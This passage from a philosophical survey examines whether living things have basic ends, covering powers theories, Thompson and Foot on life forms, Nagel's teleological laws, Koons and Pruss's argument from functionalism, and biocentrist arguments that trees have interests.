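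Tugby explains failure as interference with a power. A bird that regularly misses its prey may still have the power to kill it, if it has the right anatomy and psychology. This explanation fits the bird better than it fits a badly damaged heart. A power remains when something interferes with it, but the damaged heart could not pump even if nothing interfered. Tugby can say that pumping is characteristic of systems of that kind, but he is then relying on something much like Simpson's natures.

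The philosopher David Armstrong objected that a thing with an unused power seems to point to something that does not exist. A cube of salt that stays dry forever, for example, is directed at dissolving but never dissolves. Tugby replies that the salt is directed at dissolving in general, not at any particular event. He is a Platonist about such general types, so he thinks dissolving would exist as an abstract type even if nothing had ever dissolved, and the salt would therefore have something to be directed at. He does not explain why being related to an abstract type amounts to having it as an end, and treats this as basic.

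### What sets a tree apart from the water cycle

Some defenders of powers accept ends in lifeless nature but hold that living things have ends of a different kind. David Oderberg finds teleology in the water cycle and the rock cycle because they are systems, and calls the contrast with organic teleology "stark". On his view, evaporation has a function because it contributes to a stable, systematic process. The Thomistic Institute likewise lists at least five levels of teleology in nature. At the lowest level, a cause is merely directed toward its usual effect, as the phosphorus in a match head is directed toward flame. The water cycle belongs to the next level up.

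Tugby (2020), in *Organic Powers*, examines the contrast in detail. Oderberg proposes that only living things act on themselves for their own sake, as an animal does when it digests food. Acting on oneself is clearly not enough to set living things apart, since a coasting spaceship's inertia keeps the spaceship itself moving. Keeping oneself going doesn't seem to be enough either, since each stage of the water cycle leads to the next, and after a drought the cycle returns to its usual rhythm once the obstruction has gone.

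Oderberg explains the remaining words, "for their own sake", by saying that organisms flourish and rocks do not. Tugby argues that this leads to a dilemma. If we can understand flourishing only by knowing what it is to be alive, the explanation is circular. If we can understand it in some other way, it is no longer obvious why a water cycle in good order isn't flourishing.

For a solution, Tugby turns to E. J. Lowe, who thought that a thing's nature determines how it ought to behave. On this view, a bee ought to fly, even if a particular bee prefers to crawl. But Lowe's theory covers everything that has a nature, so it also implies that a lump of salt ought to dissolve in water. Tugby thinks the best hope for a sharp line between living and nonliving things is to say that what an organism's powers bring about is valuable for the organism, in a way that places moral demands on us. He does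 not endorse this, and he ends by considering that there may be no sharp line.

Powers by themselves give ends to many nonliving things, so powers theorists who want living things to be special need something more. They can add a claim about value, or they can add natures that belong only to unified things and argue that organisms are unified in the right way.

### Life forms and natural defects

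Thompson calls a field-guide sentence such as "The wolf hunts in packs" a natural-historical judgment, a description of how a kind of living thing lives. Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, explains that such judgments have their own kind of generality, neither universal nor statistical. The sentence about wolves is true even if some wolves hunt alone, and it would remain true if hunters scattered most of the packs. Similarly, it is true that acorns grow into oaks, although most acorns get eaten or rot.

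It is not wrong to read the sentence as describing what wolves do in normal conditions, but this explains little. It is hard to say why a forest is a normal place for a wolf and a cage is not without relying on what we already know about how wolves live.

Foot uses these judgments to define natural defect. Since oaks have deep, sturdy roots, an oak with shallow roots is defective in that respect. Her best-known animal example is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. She also argues that vices are natural defects in human beings, but one can accept what she says about oaks and wolves without accepting this claim.

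Not every generalization of this kind supports a judgment of defect. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, but a mosquito that doesn't carry it isn't defective. Moosavi explains that Thompson's judgments must be linked by phrases such as "in order to", as when we say that male peacocks have bright tails in order to attract mates. Together, such truths describe what it is for a peacock to flourish, and a dull tail is a defect because of the part a bright one plays in a peacock's life. Foot contrasts this with the blue patch on a blue tit's head. If the patch plays no part in the bird's life, a blue tit without one is unusual but not defective.

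On this version, an organism has its ends because it has a particular life form, and its parts have theirs because of what they do in that form of life. The life form is basic, and malfunction is a failure to match it. This explains both cases that cause trouble for powers. A ruined heart is defective because the human heart pumps blood, while a heart that pumped without making a sound would be no more defective than the tit without its patch.

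### Irreducible concepts and irreducible properties

Thompson writes about how we represent living things, and one of his examples is cell division. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces, but when a cell in a human body divides, the person is growing or replacing tissue. However closely we studied the dividing cell, we could not tell which was happening unless we knew what kind of creature it belonged to. This is a good reason to think we cannot define "reproduce" by what goes on inside a cell.

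Even if the concept of a life form is irreducible, life forms need not be basic features of the world. We cannot define "today" in terms of calendar dates, since someone who has lost track of the date can still know that it is raining today. But today is just one of the days on the calendar. Likewise, the difference between the amoeba and the human cell might consist in ordinary facts about the wider situation, such as the fact that amoebas come to exist through the division of other amoebas, while human beings don't come to exist through the division of a human being's cells.

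Moosavi makes a similar objection. Even if we apply this form of thought only to living things, it may fail to capture what they are. Physicists, for example, had to give up the common assumption that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. She therefore argues that biologists themselves need the concept of flourishing and use it when they attribute organizational functions.

Another critic, Fitzpatrick, gives the example of male elephant seals, who fight violently over females and are sometimes badly hurt or killed. "The male elephant seal fights for control of the harem" is a perfectly good natural-historical judgment. But Moosavi reports that Fitzpatrick explains the fighting by the spread of the genes that produce it, and denies that it has anything to do with the seals' welfare. Micah Lott replies that breeding is part of how a seal flourishes, so the fights may serve its flourishing.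 The reply is fair, but it brings flourishing close to what selection favoured. A selected-effects theorist could then accept all such judgments and say that a history of selection makes them true.

Koons has an argument that would block this. Offspring are never exact physical copies of their parents, so reproducing must mean producing another member of one's own kind. He imagines a billionaire whose factory fills barrels with copies of his genome and launches them into space. We would not say that the man had trillions of descendants. Koons also thinks we can tell biological kinds apart only by their functions. If so, natural selection, which depends on reproduction, already requires functions, so functions cannot consist in it.

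The billionaire clearly has no descendants, but a reductionist can explain why. Selection requires things that produce more things like themselves, which then do the same, and the barrels produce nothing. Bedau's clay crystals seem to meet this requirement, and we can describe how they do so without saying what anything is for. The process that selection requires does not have to be teleological, even though the concept of reproduction that we apply to wolves may well be.

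Simpson also quotes the philosopher Georg Toepfer, who writes that most biological objects don't exist as definite entities "apart from the teleological perspective". This could mean that there would be no organisms without ends, or that we could not pick organisms out. The words "perspective" and "definite" fit the second reading at least as well. Thompson and Foot make a strong case that we cannot translate our concepts of living things into other terms. A defender of primitive teleology must also argue that nothing else could make the judgments true.

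### Teleological laws

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel argues that physics and natural selection do not make it intelligible that the universe contains conscious and rational beings. He doesn't want to appeal to God, so he suggests that there may be teleological laws, which could favor an outcome without anyone having to intend it. The laws of physics would have to leave more than one future open. Teleological laws would then make some of the possible next states more likely than physics alone does, because those states are on the way to a certain outcome, such as life.

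Suppose a chain of molecules in a warm pool is about to fold into shape A or shape B, and the laws of physics give each shape a chance of 1/2. If the chain folds into A, it has a 1/5 chance of becoming a molecule that copies itself, and if it folds into B, it has no chance. The chance of getting a self-copying molecule is therefore 1/2 × 1/5, or 10 percent. If an additional law favours paths leading to such molecules and raises the chance of shape A to 4/5, the overall chance becomes 4/5 × 1/5, or 16 percent.

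The law is teleological because its bias towards shape A depends on what the shapes can lead to. An ordinary law could also make chains tend to fold into A. But suppose that in a more acidic pool only shape B can lead to a self-copying molecule. The ordinary tendency to fold into A might well be the same there, while the teleological law would favour B.

A sceptic can point out that the acidity of the pool is a fact about the present. She could list the chance of each shape at each level of acidity without mentioning life, and her list would give the same predictions. The best reply is that the list might become absurdly long. If the same bias appeared in thousands of unrelated chemical settings, with nothing in common except that the favoured step led toward life, a law that mentioned life would be far simpler, which would be a good reason to accept it. But Nagel offers his proposal as a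 speculation, and he has no evidence of such a pattern.

In 2006, John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan published a model of teleological causation that does not involve chance. In Kodaj's presentation of the model, a rock has the centre of the Earth as its end. At every moment it takes whichever available path moves it toward the centre fastest for at least a short time. If we drop the rock above a well with a bucket in the way, it lands in the bucket. Going around the bucket would eventually take it deeper, but it would have to move sideways first.

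Kodaj replies with the Moon Stone, an imaginary rock that jumps toward the Moon every five seconds. Each jump covers 99.9 percent of the remaining distance, or all of it once less than a kilometre is left. Between jumps, the rock follows Hawthorne and Nolan's rule and falls toward the Earth. If we release it on Earth, the first jump leaves it a few hundred kilometres from the Moon, the second a few hundred metres away, and the third takes it there. Its end, if it has one, is plainly to reach the Moon. But under the rule, it counts as directed toward the centre of the Earth for those fifteen seconds.

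One could probably amend the rule to exclude the Moon Stone. Kodaj's other objection is harder to meet, because it concerns ordinary cases. A foetus does not turn into a baby as fast as its biochemistry could allow, and a general may delay a campaign to win it more decisively. Speed has little to do with most of the ends people attribute to living things.

Malfunction is also a problem for teleological laws. A loaded die that favours six hasn't malfunctioned when it lands on four, and a chain of molecules hasn't malfunctioned when it folds into the less favoured shape. Someone could add that things are supposed to do what teleological laws make likely, but that would be a further assumption. Nagel's laws concern the history of the universe as a whole. They might help to explain why there are any hearts, which powers and life forms don't explain, but they don't imply that hearts are for pumping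 and not for throbbing.

Asma, in *Teleology Rises from the Grave*, traces the controversy over Nagel's book to a misunderstanding of Kant, who predicted in 1790 that there would never be a "Newton for a blade of grass". Kant thought we cannot do without asking what the parts of living things are for. This view is closer to Thompson's position than to Nagel's. One can agree that nobody will ever describe a blade of grass in purely mechanical terms and still doubt that any law of nature is biased toward producing grass.

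### Stones, thermostats and trees

Teleological laws could give living things something that stones and thermostats lack, but only if the laws happen to concern living things. In Hawthorne and Nolan's model, the thing with an end is a rock. On Nagel's proposal, the laws would have to favour some chemical steps before anything was alive, so lifeless matter would have been directed toward life.

On the powers version, a stone at least contains things that have ends. Defenders of this version disagree about thermostats. Koons would say that a thermostat, like other artifacts, has only a derivative end. Tugby suggests that thermostats may have an irreducible power to regulate temperature, since we count something as a thermostat because of what it can do, whatever it has inside. He also thinks a system can have a goal because of its own powers rather than anyone's intentions. If he is right,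 a thermostat's goal is no more derivative than a tree's, and the tree differs mainly in that it can cope with many more kinds of disturbance.

Thompson and Foot draw the sharpest line between living things and everything else. Stones have no life form, and nothing about granite is there in order to do anything. But a thermostat's manual can contain sentences that work just like those in the field guide. The thermostat has a bimetallic strip in order to gauge the temperature, and one without a strip is defective. Thompson and Foot can reply that these sentences are true because of what the designers intended, while the truth of "wolves hunt in packs" doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. This makes the wolf's end original. To show that it is also primitive, they would need to rule out other things that could make the sentence about wolves true, such as a history of selection.

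Kodaj's test for spooky teleology is useful because it requires showing that a goal-directed disposition is irreducible. A stone has no goal-directed disposition. A thermostat has a simple one, but it seems fully reducible to the strip, the switch and the heating system. A rat's ability to find food is much more impressive, but that does not make it irreducible. If organisms do have irreducible goal-directed dispositions, they have something that stones lack and thermostats seem to lack too. Kodaj thinks arguments for this are not hard to find. But an electron's charge is as irreducible as anything we know of, and it does not make the electron alive, so those arguments must be about organisms in particular, not powers in general.

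## The argument from mind

Most philosophers who hope to fit minds into the physical world are functionalists. Koons and Pruss argue that functionalism cannot work unless things with minds have innate ends, meaning ends that belong to their own nature. If they are right, many people who reject basic directedness in biology are already committed to it by their functionalism.

### Defining a state by what it does

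Functionalists define a mental state by its role. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, David Lewis describes the state as the occupant of that role, whatever the occupant is made of. Pain, for instance, is roughly the state that is caused by bodily damage and causes distress, groaning and attempts to get away. In humans, some pattern of firing neurons may play this role. If something quite different plays it in an octopus, the octopus is in pain too.

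This definition may look circular, because distress is itself a mental state. Koons and Pruss describe the standard remedy, due to the logician Frank Ramsey. We write down the whole true theory of psychology, replace each mental word with a variable, and claim that there are states related as the theory describes. "Damage causes pain, and pain causes distress and groaning" becomes "there are states x and y such that damage causes x, and x causes y and groaning". No mental words remain, and a thing has a mind if it has states that fit the full pattern.

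Koons and Pruss first argue that this pattern has to concern how a system *normally* works. They point out that an adder, a component of a computer that adds its inputs, can't be defined as something whose output always is, or always would be, the sum, because any real component can err. If a stray particle disturbs the circuit and it outputs 6 for 2 + 3, the component is still an adder. Minds go wrong much more often, and no theory could list every injury and illness that might disrupt them. People with locked-in syndrome can hardly move, so damage no longer makes them pull away, but they can still be in pain. Pruss (2015) adds that many malfunctions of the brain leave us conscious.

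A puzzle from Saul Kripke seems to support this step. It uses quaddition, an invented operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applies the puzzle to machines. If a machine answers "5" to 68 + 57, nothing in its behaviour settles whether it is a faulty adder or a working quadder. Saying that it would have answered 125 if it had not malfunctioned doesn't settle this either, since that assumes it is an adder. But Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, argues that philosophers have wrongly equated computing errors with malfunctions. If he is right, an adder's mistakes need not show that it is failing to perform its function.

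The rest of the argument eliminates ways of saying what normal working consists in:

1. If functionalism is true, having a mind consists in having states that play certain roles.
2. Minds can malfunction, so these roles must concern how a thing normally works.
3. How a thing normally works does not consist in what it does, would do or would probably do.
4. It does not consist in what makers, users or communities intend.
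5. It does not consist in what natural selection favoured.
6. The only remaining option is that a thing works normally when it does what its innate powers are directed toward.
7. So if functionalism is true, anything with a mind has innate ends.

### The device that never acts

A simple functionalist theory might be a list of statements such as "if the system is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state T". In elementary logic, such a statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false. The Moon never receives the inputs, so every statement on the list is true of it. As Koons and Pruss remark, the Moon would then have a human-level mind, though one that never thinks about anything.

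It seems better to list what the system *would* do if it received the inputs, but what a thing would do can differ from what it is disposed to do. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) describes a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will instantly cast a spell to stop it being fragile if anything strikes it. The glass is exactly like the others from its production line, so it is fragile, yet it would not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. He credits the discovery to C. B. Martin, whose own example, according to *Minkish dispositions*, is a dead wire attached to a machine that would make it live at the first touch.

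For the mind, Koons and Pruss borrow a standby device from Harry Frankfurt, who used it to argue that people can act freely even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan at noon, feels pain, and pulls her hand away one second later. A functionalist who defines mental states by conditionals might need both of these to be true of her at noon:

- If she were in pain, she would pull her hand away.
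- If she were feeling a pleasant warmth instead, she would leave it there.

In a variant of the case, a device monitors her brain. It has a script in which she pulls her hand away at one second past noon, and if she were about to do anything else, it would make her follow the script. She pulls her hand away on her own, so the device does nothing. The first conditional is still true, but the second is false, because if she had felt a pleasant warmth, the device would have made her pull her hand away anyway.

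We can extend the script to cover every moment and every state of her mind. Then whatever state she had been in at one moment, she would have gone into the scripted state at the next. Pain and warmth then no longer differ in what they would make her do, so on the functionalist's definition she isn't in pain. But she obviously is, because everything in her brain happened just as it would have without the device.

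Probabilities don't help, since a device can change what is likely without acting. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses Derek Shiller's case of a bystander next to a bomb that has a high chance of exploding every millisecond but, by luck, never does. At every moment the bystander's brain is far more likely to be vaporised than to enter its next normal state, yet he seems to be conscious throughout.

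Lewis thought finkish cases refute only the simplest conditional analyses. On his repaired analysis, a glass is fragile if it has an intrinsic property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break if the glass were struck and kept that property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass meets this condition, since it would have broken if it had kept its structure. A functionalist can similarly say that the bystander's neurons would have fired as usual if they had kept their structure.

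The repair works less well for the cook. The device might force her neurons to fire without rewiring them, so she would have pulled her hand away even with her wiring intact. This is masking, in which something blocks a disposition without removing it, as an antidote blocks a poison. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, notes that Alexander Bird and Sungho Choi have used masking against Lewis, and assesses several defences.

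One defence is to ignore anything outside the system. Koons and Pruss answer that the device could be inside it. For example, a strange disorder might cause the brain's hearing centre to monitor everything else and stand ready to intervene. But they also allow functional roles to belong to subsystems as small as a logic gate, and the hearing centre is outside the system for pain even though it is inside the skull. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, suggests that nothing intrinsic to a thing can act as a fink on its dispositions, though Lewis thought otherwise.

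Ignoring outside influences creates a problem, because brains need some of them, such as external pressure, to work. If we ignore only the *abnormal* ones, we need to know what is normal, which is what the conditionals were meant to establish. This is a real difficulty, but it affects glasses as much as brains. Martin concluded from such cases that dispositions are irreducible. Even if he was right, that would show only that the cook's brain has the kind of directedness a glass has.

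A functionalist can also avoid the conditionals by defining pain in terms of actual causes and effects. The burn caused the cook's state, which caused her to pull her hand away, and the device caused nothing. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* recommends a view of this kind, which Koons and Pruss don't include in their list of options.

The usual worry is that without conditionals too many things will count as having minds. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats Colin Klein's example of a videotape of someone's life, which can go through the same sequence of states as the person without having a mind. But the images on a tape don't cause one another, so the definition already excludes the tape.

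The view works less well for beliefs. A sleeping geographer believes that Lima is in Peru, though her belief may not be causing anything at the moment. Functionalists probably need actual causes for pains and something like Lewis's dispositions for beliefs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes another compromise. It keeps the conditionals but counts only causal structure intrinsic to the system, so attaching idle machinery to the system makes no difference.

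### Other members of the kind, makers and users

We can't use any of these repairs to work out what a ruined part is supposed to do, since it may have lost the relevant structure for good. One could look instead at what such parts do in other members of the kind. Lewis took this approach to an imaginary madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. According to Lewis, the madman is in pain because his state is the one that plays the role of pain in human beings generally. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also denies that we should work out a person's beliefs and desires as if he were the only one of his kind.

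Koons and Pruss object that this is circular, because functionalists wanted to use the roles to determine what kind of system we have. It also fails for a mind that is the only one of its kind. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) draws a stranger consequence from Lewis's account. Suppose a man is in a state that plays the role of hunger in him but of pain in nearly everyone else. On Lewis's account he is in pain, but if someone killed nearly everyone else, his pain could turn into hunger without any change in him. *Of mice and madmen* argues that Lewis's method even allows us to interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. So Koons and Pruss have good reason not to define normal working by statistics.

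They then argue that a designer's intentions can't explain what the parts of a mind are supposed to do, as they can for a hammer. If they did, everything with a mind would have to be an artifact. Its designer would also need a mind, and so an earlier designer, without end. Shared rules lead to the same regress, because a community can have a rule only if its members already have beliefs and intentions. Sharks also seem to have minds, though they live alone and don't follow anyone's rules.

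This argument is convincing as long as every designer's mind has to fit the functionalist's definition. A theist could stop the regress with a God whose mind does not fit it. Pruss admits that Aristotelian functionalism cannot apply to the simple God of classical theism, and suggests that God may have a "mind" only by analogy. If that suggestion is acceptable, a defender of design can use it too, but could not then offer functionalism as a theory of every mind.

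### Natural selection and the Great Grazing Ground

On a selected-effects version of functionalism, a part of the brain works normally when it does what selection favoured it for doing. Koons and Pruss object that consciousness would then appear one generation after the neural structures responsible for it. They imagine Sim, the first of our ancestors with these structures. On this view, Sim was not conscious, because selection had not yet favoured the structures, but Sim's children were. The children behaved much as Sim did, so their consciousness made no difference to their behaviour.

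Their main objection relies on a principle they call the almost global supervenience of physical minds. A region of spacetime is impotent if nothing in it can affect what happens outside it. The principle is that if two worlds are exact physical duplicates except in an impotent region R, then one contains an instance of mindedness outside R if and only if the other contains an exactly similar instance outside R.

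Koons and Pruss compare two imaginary worlds. In the first, history on Earth looks much as it does here, but whenever an organism is about to die, it vanishes to the Great Grazing Ground, an infinite impotent region, and a perfect fake corpse takes its place. The organism dies on arrival. Since only the location of the deaths has changed, a selected-effects theorist should agree that this Earth has minds. The second world is the same outside the Great Grazing Ground, but inside it immortal aliens rescue every organism that arrives, and the organism and its descendants live and reproduce forever. Koons and Pruss conclude that the second world has no natural selection, because nothing ever dies or stops reproducing.

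On the selected-effects version, then, the second Earth has no minds, although it is an exact duplicate of the first. That contradicts the principle. If we rejected the principle, aliens who cannot affect the Earth would still determine whether anyone there has a mind, which Koons and Pruss call "worse than magic".

But selection probably hasn't stopped on the second Earth. Rabbits that see foxes coming still leave more offspring *on Earth* than rabbits that don't, and this explains why most rabbits there have good eyes. The explanation holds whether the missing rabbits are dead or living elsewhere. Millikan's definition may need to be amended to refer to a local population rather than a whole family of organisms, but biologists already study selection within populations.

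The principle also allows minds to depend on history, because the past can affect the present and so isn't an impotent region. A selected-effects theorist can therefore keep the principle and accept that neither Sim nor Swampman has a mind. But dependence on history is much harder to accept for pain than for the function of a heart, since a creature that screams when it gets burnt seems to be in pain whatever its ancestry. It is more plausible that what a state represents depends on history. For example, whether something in a frog's brain represents flies or any small moving speck may well depend on what it did for earlier frogs.

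John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's forward-looking account, which explains functions by a present tendency to promote survival, doesn't help much. Koons and Pruss reply that if this means survival in a normal environment, we still need to know what is normal. If it means survival in whatever environment we are actually in, they argue, the account implausibly implies that we could tell our surroundings were still normal just by noticing that we were thinking.

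The elimination has a larger gap, because Koons and Pruss discuss intentions, selection and Aristotelian powers but not the organizational account, on which the needs of the rest of the body set the standard for each part. That account gives the same answer about both Earths and is compatible with Sim being conscious. Its weakness is that reasoning well can lead to death. A soldier who reasons correctly that he must throw himself on a grenade has not malfunctioned. An organizational theorist would have to appeal to what reasoning usually contributes to someone's survival, and relying on what is usual brings back some of the problems with statistics.

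Koons and Pruss also grant that they could have left normality unanalysed. So even if every reduction failed, a functionalist might accept a basic fact about how a mind normally works without accepting that anything in it is directed toward an end. Pruss (2004) had earlier argued for irreducible ends in another way, in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*. He claimed that if someone made a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, standard functionalism would imply that there were three minds, or perhaps only one, when there should be two.

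### Thought and knowledge

Koons has extended the argument from having a mind to thinking and knowing. He holds that thoughts can be *about* things only if the thinker's faculties can work well or badly. He imagines a factory where over a billion workers follow a rule book to pass signals they don't understand, so that the factory as a whole satisfies the functionalist's conditionals. He says the factory does not think, because nothing in its operation marks any of its conditions as a disease or injury of the whole.

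Pruss makes a similar claim about Leibniz's mill, a supposedly conscious machine large enough to walk around in. He thinks it is easier to believe the mill is conscious if we suppose its gears have an innate purpose. That may be true, but it's unclear why a purpose should matter so much. Hearts are for pumping, and nobody thinks this makes them even slightly conscious.

The argument about knowledge begins with a man who derives Pythagoras's theorem from Euclid's axioms. Every step is valid, but he takes each one only because a Ouija board approves it. He doesn't know the theorem, so following good rules by accident is not enough for knowledge. Koons concludes that the rules of good reasoning must guide a thinker, and can do so only if thinkers have a basic biological teleology.

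He adds that natural selection could not be the source of these rules. Suppose an intelligent species evolves among neighbours who often commit a certain fallacy, and its members survive because they commit it too. If selection determined what counts as good reasoning, the fallacy would be good reasoning for that species.

That is a strong objection to anyone who defines good reasoning by natural selection, but hardly anyone needs to define it that way. The fallacy is bad because it leads from truths to falsehoods, whatever the brain is for. The obvious fault in relying on the Ouija board doesn't involve ends either. The man would have followed it just as readily to a false conclusion, unlike someone who sees why the steps are valid. A reductionist still has the hard problem of explaining how physical creatures come to see such things. Koons's solution is that a thought about triangles literally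 contains the property of being triangular, which then helps to cause further thoughts about triangles. This isn't obviously easier to accept than what it is meant to explain.

### Functionalism without norms

The second premise, that the roles must concern normal working, is also open to question. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) quotes David Chalmers's definition of a functional organization in terms of its components, the possible states of each, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. The definition does not mention what any component is supposed to do. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers argues that experience arises from this kind of organization, whatever the physical material.

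Chalmers's definition still relies on dependencies, so it may need one of the repairs for finkish cases. But it makes malfunction much less important. Many people with locked-in syndrome have lost the connection to their muscles, but most of their brain still works as before, and the states that cause their distress are still there. A hallucination can be conscious because of what it causes, such as fear and false beliefs, even if no healthy brain would have produced it. And if a stroke leaves someone blind, her doctor may care that her visual cortex is supposed to let her see, but that fact doesn't seem to contribute to her present experience.

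Similarly, when a stray particle makes the adder give one wrong answer, it still has the wiring that makes it add. If its wiring is so damaged that it could never add again, we may still call it an adder because somebody made it for adding. But a theory of the mind does not obviously need a comparable sense in which a destroyed part of the brain still plays its old role.

A functionalist who gives this reply has to deny that Lewis's madman is in pain, unless his state has more of the usual causes and effects than Lewis describes. She also has to let "pain" cover states with similar but not identical roles, since no two brains are organized in exactly the same way. Neither consequence seems very hard to accept, because the madman is imaginary and most of our words for mental states are already vague.

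### From minds to bacteria

Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that functionalists have to accept innate ends. Someone who can't believe in such ends could reject functionalism instead, as dualists, who think the mind is not physical, already do.

Even for a convinced functionalist, the argument supports only ends that concern the workings of a mind. It might show that a dog's visual system is for seeing, but not that the dog's heart is for pumping, since a heart has no role in the functionalist's definition of any mental state. A functionalist who accepts basic ends for dogs' minds has less reason to reject them for dogs' hearts, but she could still explain the function of hearts by natural selection.

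The argument is even harder to extend to bacteria and oaks, assuming that they don't have minds. Pruss infers that only organisms have minds, which rules out computers, but this doesn't imply that *every* organism has the ends that minds require. Koons treats his arguments as a good reason to attribute basic powers to human beings. He says the importance and success of biology make it reasonable to extend such powers to all living things. But a botanist can discover what roots do, and how they came to do it, whether or not their directedness is basic. The success of botany therefore gives little reason to attribute basic powers to oaks.

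## The argument from interests

Gardeners say that watering a tree in a dry summer is good for it and that pouring acid on its roots is bad for it. If this is literally true, things can be good or bad for the tree itself, not only for people who like its shade. Philosophers then say that the tree has interests, or a good of its own. In environmental ethics, biocentrists hold that all living things have interests that we ought to take into account, and many argue from biological functions to interests. Unlike the argument from mind, this argument would apply to oaks and yeast, but it may need functions of a kind that no reductive account can provide.

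Having an interest in something is different from taking an interest in it. Holm (2012), in *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, repeats the philosopher Gary Varner's example of Jane, who reads that vitamin C is good for her and sets out to buy some. If brain damage left her unable to think about vitamins, vitamin C would still be good for her. So the fact that trees don't want anything doesn't show that they have no interests.

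Talk of what is good for trees might still be a figure of speech. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that a plant needs water only as a car needs petrol, and that both needs depend on what people want from the plant or the car. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, points out that weedkiller is a counterexample. We buy it because it is bad for weeds, so it would be strange to say it is good for them because it gives us what we want. But he grants that the way people talk is at best a starting point.

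### From functions to ends, and from ends to interests

The argument has two steps:

1. The parts of a tree have functions.
2. So the tree has ends, such as growth and survival.
3. So the tree has a good of its own, and whatever helps it reach its ends is good for it.

The step from functions to ends relies on the difference between what a part does and what it is supposed to do. According to Moosavi, when we say that the function of roots is to absorb nutrients, we imply that they are supposed to do so in service of the tree's development or survival. If so, there must be an end that the roots serve, and it seems to be the tree's.

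The step from ends to interests relies on the assumption that reaching an end is good for whatever has it. Moosavi accepts this for trees but not in general. Eyes are for seeing, but when they see, the animal benefits, not the eyes. An exercise routine can have the purpose of making someone fitter, but the routine itself doesn't benefit when it works. So we can't infer that a thing has interests just because it has an end.

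John Basl has developed the argument in the most detail, and he supports both steps with definitions. An organism has E as an end if and only if there was selection for E among the individual organisms it descends from. Something is good for the organism if and only if it promotes one of its ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. These definitions give a fairly definite answer to what is good for a tree that doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it.

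### The knife

A chef's knife is also functionally organized. Its curved blade lets it rock, and its edge is sharp enough for fine cuts. If functional organization is enough for having interests, the knife has interests too. When cooks say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, they mean that hand washing keeps it cutting well. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, calls the implication that things like knives have interests the problem of scope, and many critics think it refutes the argument.

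Varner answers that only functions produced by natural selection give rise to interests. On his view, an organism has an interest in whatever contributes to one of its biological functions, and he accepts the selected-effects account of those functions. A tree's leaves have the function of enabling photosynthesis and need light for it, so the tree has an interest in light. A knife isn't a product of natural selection, so it has no interests.

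This excludes the knife, but Varner doesn't explain why the kind of selection should matter. It also doesn't exclude Bedau's clay crystals, if they undergo natural selection. Basl (2017), in *A trilemma for teleological individualism*, argues that natural selection can't even restrict ends to individual organisms, because selection would have to act on individual organisms alone, and none of the main theories of what selection acts on supports this.

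To make his objection, Holm imagines Arto, a cell that scientists build entirely from non-living materials. Arto goes further than the cell that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made in 2010, when they put a copy of a bacterium's genome into a living cell whose own genome they had removed. Holm doesn't regard that cell as a radical break with evolution, because its genome was a copy of a natural one and the rest of the cell had evolved. Arto's membrane controls what enters and leaves, and Arto uses some of what enters to maintain the membrane. On Varner's account, membrane damage so severe that Arto can't survive isn't bad for Arto, because Arto has no ancestors, though the same damage would be bad for a yeast cell. Arto's descendants would acquire interests only if they came to vary in ways that selection could act on. Varner accepts such consequences and admits that they make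 his case for biocentrism only partial.

As with Nguyen's similar cell, a selected-effects theorist can reasonably say that Arto's membrane has no function yet. But it is much harder to believe that Arto's ancestry affects whether the damage harms it. As McShane (2019) explains in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, what benefits or harms a thing depends on what happens to it now and in the future, while selection concerns what helped its ancestors.

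Even in ordinary plants, a trait can do what selection favoured it for and still harm the organism. McShane describes a plant from a warm, moist climate, where selection favoured leaf pores that release a lot of water because this kept the plant's ancestors cool. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores may go on releasing a lot of water until the loss kills the plant.

Basl replies that ends are nested. The pores are for releasing a lot of water, but also for releasing an amount that suits the environment, and for helping the plant survive and reproduce. McShane objects that a helpful new mutation still couldn't be in the plant's interest, since it has no history of selection. This seems wrong, because on Basl's definition anything that promotes an old end is good for the plant, even if the thing itself is new. For example, water from a garden hose is good for a tree because it helps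 the tree survive, even though the tree's ancestors didn't evolve with hoses.

Her other objection is stronger. Even if survival and reproduction are the ends that matter most, they can conflict. A plant might respond to drought by putting all its energy into seeds and then die. McShane thinks the plant would be sacrificing its own good for its offspring, whereas Nguyen counts reproduction as a good even for animals that die from it. We can't tell who is right from a history of selection, since selection favours whatever leaves more descendants.

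### Made for a use

Paul Taylor answers the problem of scope by saying that a machine's goals are derivative, while a living thing's are original. Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that this distinction doesn't help on either of two natural readings of "derivative".

A thing that exists only because it is useful to someone else can still have interests. Most crops exist because people wanted to eat them. Basl imagines a drought striking a field of corn that a farmer has abandoned. The drought is bad for the corn, though nobody is waiting for the harvest. Basl and Sandler make the same point about a selectively bred sheep, since breaking its legs would be bad for it whatever we wanted it for. The corn is the better example, because a sheep can suffer and so has interests on almost anyone's view.

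It could instead mean that we have to mention someone else's intentions to explain why a thing has its ends. But a promotion is good for someone even if their parents influenced their choice of career. Basl also notes that dogs are the way they are partly because of what early humans intended.

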